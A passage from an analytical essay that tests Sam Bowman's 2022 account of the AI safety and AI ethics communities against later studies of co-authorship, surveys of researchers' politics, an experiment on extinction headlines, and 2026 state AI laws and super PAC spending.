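| Confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

To count as integration, a paper has to show how one problem belongs to both fields. Bowman's entry asserts an overlap without working through an example, so on these scales it might well count as disengagement rather than coexistence.

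About 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers refer to the other field, but most of those mention it only in passing and still count as disengaged. Less than 2% of all papers work on a shared problem in depth. These papers tend to concern human values. About 31% of them deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers, and none deals with robustness to attacks, which 20% of disengaged papers cover. This gives some support to Bowman's remark that technical work in AI ethics often deals with alignment, because the fields most often meet on questions about whose values a system should follow.

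The scores are only moderately reliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked every paper that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes, but only 100 of the disengaged ones. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their initial agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. They also left out self-described "sociotechnical AI safety" work, which tries to bring social science into the field, so they may have missed some of the best examples of joint work.

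Open hostility is rare in these papers, though confrontation is more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%). But the two sides argue largely on social media and in magazines, so research papers are a poor place to look for hostility. A researcher who regards the other field as a fraud may never cite it, and would then count as disengaged, just like someone who has never heard of it.

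Roytburg and Miller suspect that two complaints keep the fields apart: that existential risk distracts from present harms, and, from engineers, that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a system. They didn't test either explanation. Differences in training, funding or methods could produce the same pattern of co-authorship as mutual dislike, and neither study collected data on funding or on what researchers think of one another. Separating these causes would require interviewing the researchers or checking whether joint workshops lead to more co-authored papers.

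## Politics and strategy in practice since 2022

Papers and co-authorships reveal little about politics, so assessing Sam Bowman's political claims requires other evidence. He wrote that people in AI ethics tend to be openly left-wing and adversarial toward big tech, while people in AI safety avoid contentious topics and build coalitions. Some people in AI ethics would have disputed his description of them even in 2022. His description of AI safety was fair at the time, but much of it no longer holds.

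### An ethics conference with corporate sponsors

In June 2022, ten weeks before the guide, Young, Katell and Krafft criticized FAccT, the main AI ethics conference, in its own proceedings. They argued in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that the conference created the appearance of agreement on an AI ethics that was "technical, apolitical, documentation-oriented, and unregulated". Bowman uses FAccT's name for the whole community, so if they are right, his description fits only part of it.

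Their main example is a 2021 FAccT paper about Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants. Applicants take tests, and a model scores how closely they resemble employees whom the employer considers successful. Researchers at Northeastern University found that the software met an American guideline on discrimination, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If the software passes 50% of men, for example, it should pass at least 40% of women.

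Young and colleagues objected that Pymetrics had set the audit's scope and helped pay for it, and that four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The first author also sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. Pymetrics later advertised its product as independently audited. The Northeastern team had disclosed all these ties, and Young and colleagues don't show that its result was wrong. They complain that a narrow test chosen by the company came to stand for fairness in general.

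They also counted industry ties. At least nine members of the steering committee and one of the executive committee listed a technology firm as their affiliation, while nobody on the executive committee came from a civil rights or activist group. Six of the eleven sponsors in 2021 were technology companies. Two of them were DeepMind and OpenAI, which Bowman lists among the core institutions of AI safety, so these two companies were supporting both communities.

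These counts show that companies had access to the conference, but not how much they influenced it. Young and colleagues give no committee sizes, so the nine could be a large or small share. Their paper also passed FAccT's peer review, which suggests that the conference tolerated hostility to its sponsors. Bowman's description seems right for a vocal wing of AI ethics that considered the rest of the community too friendly to industry.

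The split was still there when FAccT met in Rio de Janeiro in 2024. *What the FAccT?*, published in the newsletter Computer Says Maybe, described tension between people aligned with industry and people challenging it, and mocked calls at the conference to separate politics from science. Effective altruists also attended, and the writer reported "probably my longest conversation with someone from the AI safety community". This is only one visitor's impression.

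### Safety researchers' politics

AI safety researchers also lean left. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. About 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four called themselves conservative. Any political difference between the two communities is therefore probably less in their members' private opinions than in how openly they act on them.

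Berg and colleagues recruited almost all respondents through LessWrong and offered to donate $40 to a safety organization for each eligible response. About 60% of respondents had been involved in the field for less than two years, and two-fifths of the donations went to AI Safety Camp, a program for newcomers. The survey therefore probably describes young, online researchers better than senior ones, although 18% of respondents said they led or helped to lead an organization. Even so, the sample would have to be very unusual to miss a large group of conservatives.

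Roughly two-thirds of respondents seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. A pause is about the most contentious policy the field could ask for, so by 2024 many researchers held views that the field's quiet political style didn't reflect.

The news site Transformer has examined that style in two articles. Transformer's main donor, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of AI safety, so the criticism comes from close to the field. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, describes a field that for years dealt privately with researchers, executives and officials and deliberately left the public out. One reason was a fear that publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the danger helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Bowman doesn't mention this reason and explains the field's caution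 by the limits of national law. But people who think attention itself is dangerous would avoid public campaigns even if national law worked perfectly.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for many of the field's training programs and nonprofits, and that researchers often live with, work with or date one another. Many post their findings on LessWrong instead of submitting them to journals or conferences. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, heard three explanations from safety researchers outside universities: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. Any of these could contribute to the gap in co-authorship without any dislike of AI ethics.

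### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some researchers have tried to bring the two communities together. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, describes a workshop where people from both discussed common problems. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT used an argument from AI safety to make a case for inclusion. A system that strongly optimizes a measurable stand-in for what people want may sacrifice anything the measure leaves out. Designers are likely to leave out what matters to people they never consulted, so consulting more people makes the system safer.

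Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented an experiment along these lines. A model trained on rules that members of the public had written online did modestly better on tests of bias than one trained on researchers' rules. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut raised the harder problem that people have no single set of desires to align an AI with. The workshop shows that willing researchers can find shared problems, though people who accept such an invitation are probably the easiest to reconcile.

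Brian J. Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, thinks that a shared vocabulary could do harm. On 1 November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris used "AI safety" to cover both threats to humanity and harms to individuals and vulnerable groups. Two weeks later, Chen's *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023) compared this to the Truman administration's promise to protect Black Americans from mob violence through a "right to safety". Chen follows the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who argues that this promise turned a demand for racial equality into a project to modernize the police, and so helped fill American prisons. Chen fears that activists who adopt the language of safety will end up supervising audits and risk reports while companies keep collecting data and weakening workers.

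One historical analogy can't show that this will happen with AI. The Pymetrics audit is better evidence that Chen's fear is realistic, because a company did use a narrow technical check to reassure the public. But that audit came out of AI ethics, under the name of fairness, two years before Harris's speech. Activists can end up with weak audits whatever they call their cause, and the name matters less than who pays for an audit and who decides what it covers.

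Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint about distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the US and the rest in the UK. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts, one group about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

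Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had these effects on ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
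| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, which makes some chance findings likely. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The drop of 0.42 in Study 2, the only hint of distraction, narrowly missed the usual threshold. The drop didn't recur in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants, compared with 3,000 in Study 2. People in all the groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

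This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make the public forget about bias or job losses, but it can't rule out that years of coverage would. It also doesn't settle the complaint about money and officials' time, because a funder can't spend the same dollar twice, even if people can worry about two problems at once. A position paper by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, points out that Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to safety research focused on alignment. But showing distraction would require knowing where the money would otherwise have gone. A funder with roots in effective altruism might well have spent it on pandemics or malaria rather than on algorithmic bias.

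If anything, safety advocates need the other community's issues to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that messages about extinction had not mobilized people for long, and that people become more concerned about AI when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

People in AI safety disagree about whether to build a popular movement. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress would legislate on AI in any case, and would leave out the safety community's concerns unless the community allied with organized groups of voters. The commentator Anton Leicht replied that a popular movement might drop extinction from its demands, since child safety and data centers attract more support. He also worried that the field would lose its reputation for expertise if the movement were badly run.

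### From open letters to election campaigns

The field had begun to move into open politics with the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused to pause. It also cited *Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors responded with what Bristow and colleagues count among the most deeply felt criticisms of the letter. The paper's authors blamed present harms on the companies that build and deploy AI, and called for laws requiring those companies to disclose their training data and holding them accountable for their products. Both sides were now asking for regulation, though for different reasons.

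Three states have since passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

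Bowman reported a popular view among governance people that sweeping regulation was premature, and these laws don't really contradict it. They mostly require disclosure and let companies decide whether to build a model. They also resemble the measures for transparency and outside scrutiny that AI ethics researchers have long wanted. But they have been contentious. Leading the Future, a campaign network funded by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars against Alex Bores, the main author of the New York law, when he ran for Congress.

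Safety-minded donors responded with political spending of their own. Much of the money on both sides went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on advertising but can't coordinate it with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts AI-focused super PAC spending in the 2026 midterms at $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from groups wanting more regulation and $27.9 million from groups wanting less. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives a total of $79 million. Anthropic, Bowman's employer, gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to several of the pro-regulation super PACs.

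Anthropic employees also gave more than $880,000 directly to campaigns by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Most of the money came in large gifts, and the top recipients were Bores and Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass California's law. Jan Leike, who runs alignment research at Anthropic, gave more than $24,000 and has also donated to both the Republican and Democratic super PACs in the Public First network.

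Leike's donations only partly fit Bowman's description. Public First deliberately backed candidates of both parties, so the preference for coalitions had survived, but the habit of avoiding contentious politics had not. AI ethics, the community Bowman called adversarial, had "influence but no political spending", according to Gage, while the one he called cautious helped to outspend the industry. The lack of spending is weak evidence of how political AI ethics people are, since many of them work at universities and charities, which US law bars from backing candidates.

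A second group of pro-regulation campaigners was much more partisan. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together drew support from teachers' unions, AI-industry employees and Democratic donors, and wanted to make it politically damaging to accept the industry's money. Gage calls these campaigners "AI Populists" and separates them from AI safety because they worry mainly about who controls AI, but the campaign-finance tracker she uses lists both organizations as "pro-safety". Whether AI safety has become partisan therefore depends partly on whether these campaigners count as part of it.

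All eleven of the populists' general-election targets lost, though the list includes Senator Jon Husted twice because both organizations opposed him. Leading the Future lost all three of its competitive races. Its biggest general-election bet was in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which also quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

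The results don't show that the money worked. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and ten of the populists' eleven targets were Republicans. In Gage's account of the Public First network, the four Democrats won, including Wiener, while four of the five Republicans lost. One would expect much the same pattern if only party had mattered. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but many of them may have voted for their usual party anyway. Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures.

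Hashim still expected the election to change the law. He predicted that early in 2027 Congress would pass a bill requiring tests and official approval for the most powerful models, although the president would have to sign it. Many people in AI governance had considered that kind of sweeping rule premature in 2022. The campaign could also backfire. In *the flood*, Leicht warned that money flowing through a few visible groups galvanizes opponents, and that industry spending had already led some candidates to stop talking about AI.

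### Labs elsewhere

Bowman's strategic argument depends on the premise that American or European rules can't stop a dangerous lab in another country. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. It was the strongest model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone could download. A national law can't recall such a model once people in other countries have copies.

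Scott Alexander based his estimate of one to two years, made a year earlier, on computing power. Benchmarks may also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is in the abilities that worry people most. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a gap about twice as long as Raschka's.

If American labs stopped for six months, as the 2023 letter asked, and a Chinese lab three months behind kept working at its old pace, the Chinese lab would catch up halfway through the pause and finish three months ahead. It might slow down, because a follower can copy the leader's published methods and train on its models' answers, and a pause would leave it with less to copy. Even so, Bowman's premise is now a serious objection to a long pause by one country alone. It is a much weaker objection to the state laws, since writing a safety framework or reporting an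 incident shouldn't delay a company by anything close to three months.

The premise supports pursuing stronger measures through an international agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It is only a proposal so far. Transformer had judged in the spring that a treaty to pause the race looked fairly unattainable, partly because the US had lost influence abroad.

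Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, as Business Quarter (2026) reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. Britain would be more convincing in asking other countries to accept independent checks if it already required them at home, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. The American states legislated first, and their rules on incident reports and audits already cover part of what Britain wants other countries to accept.
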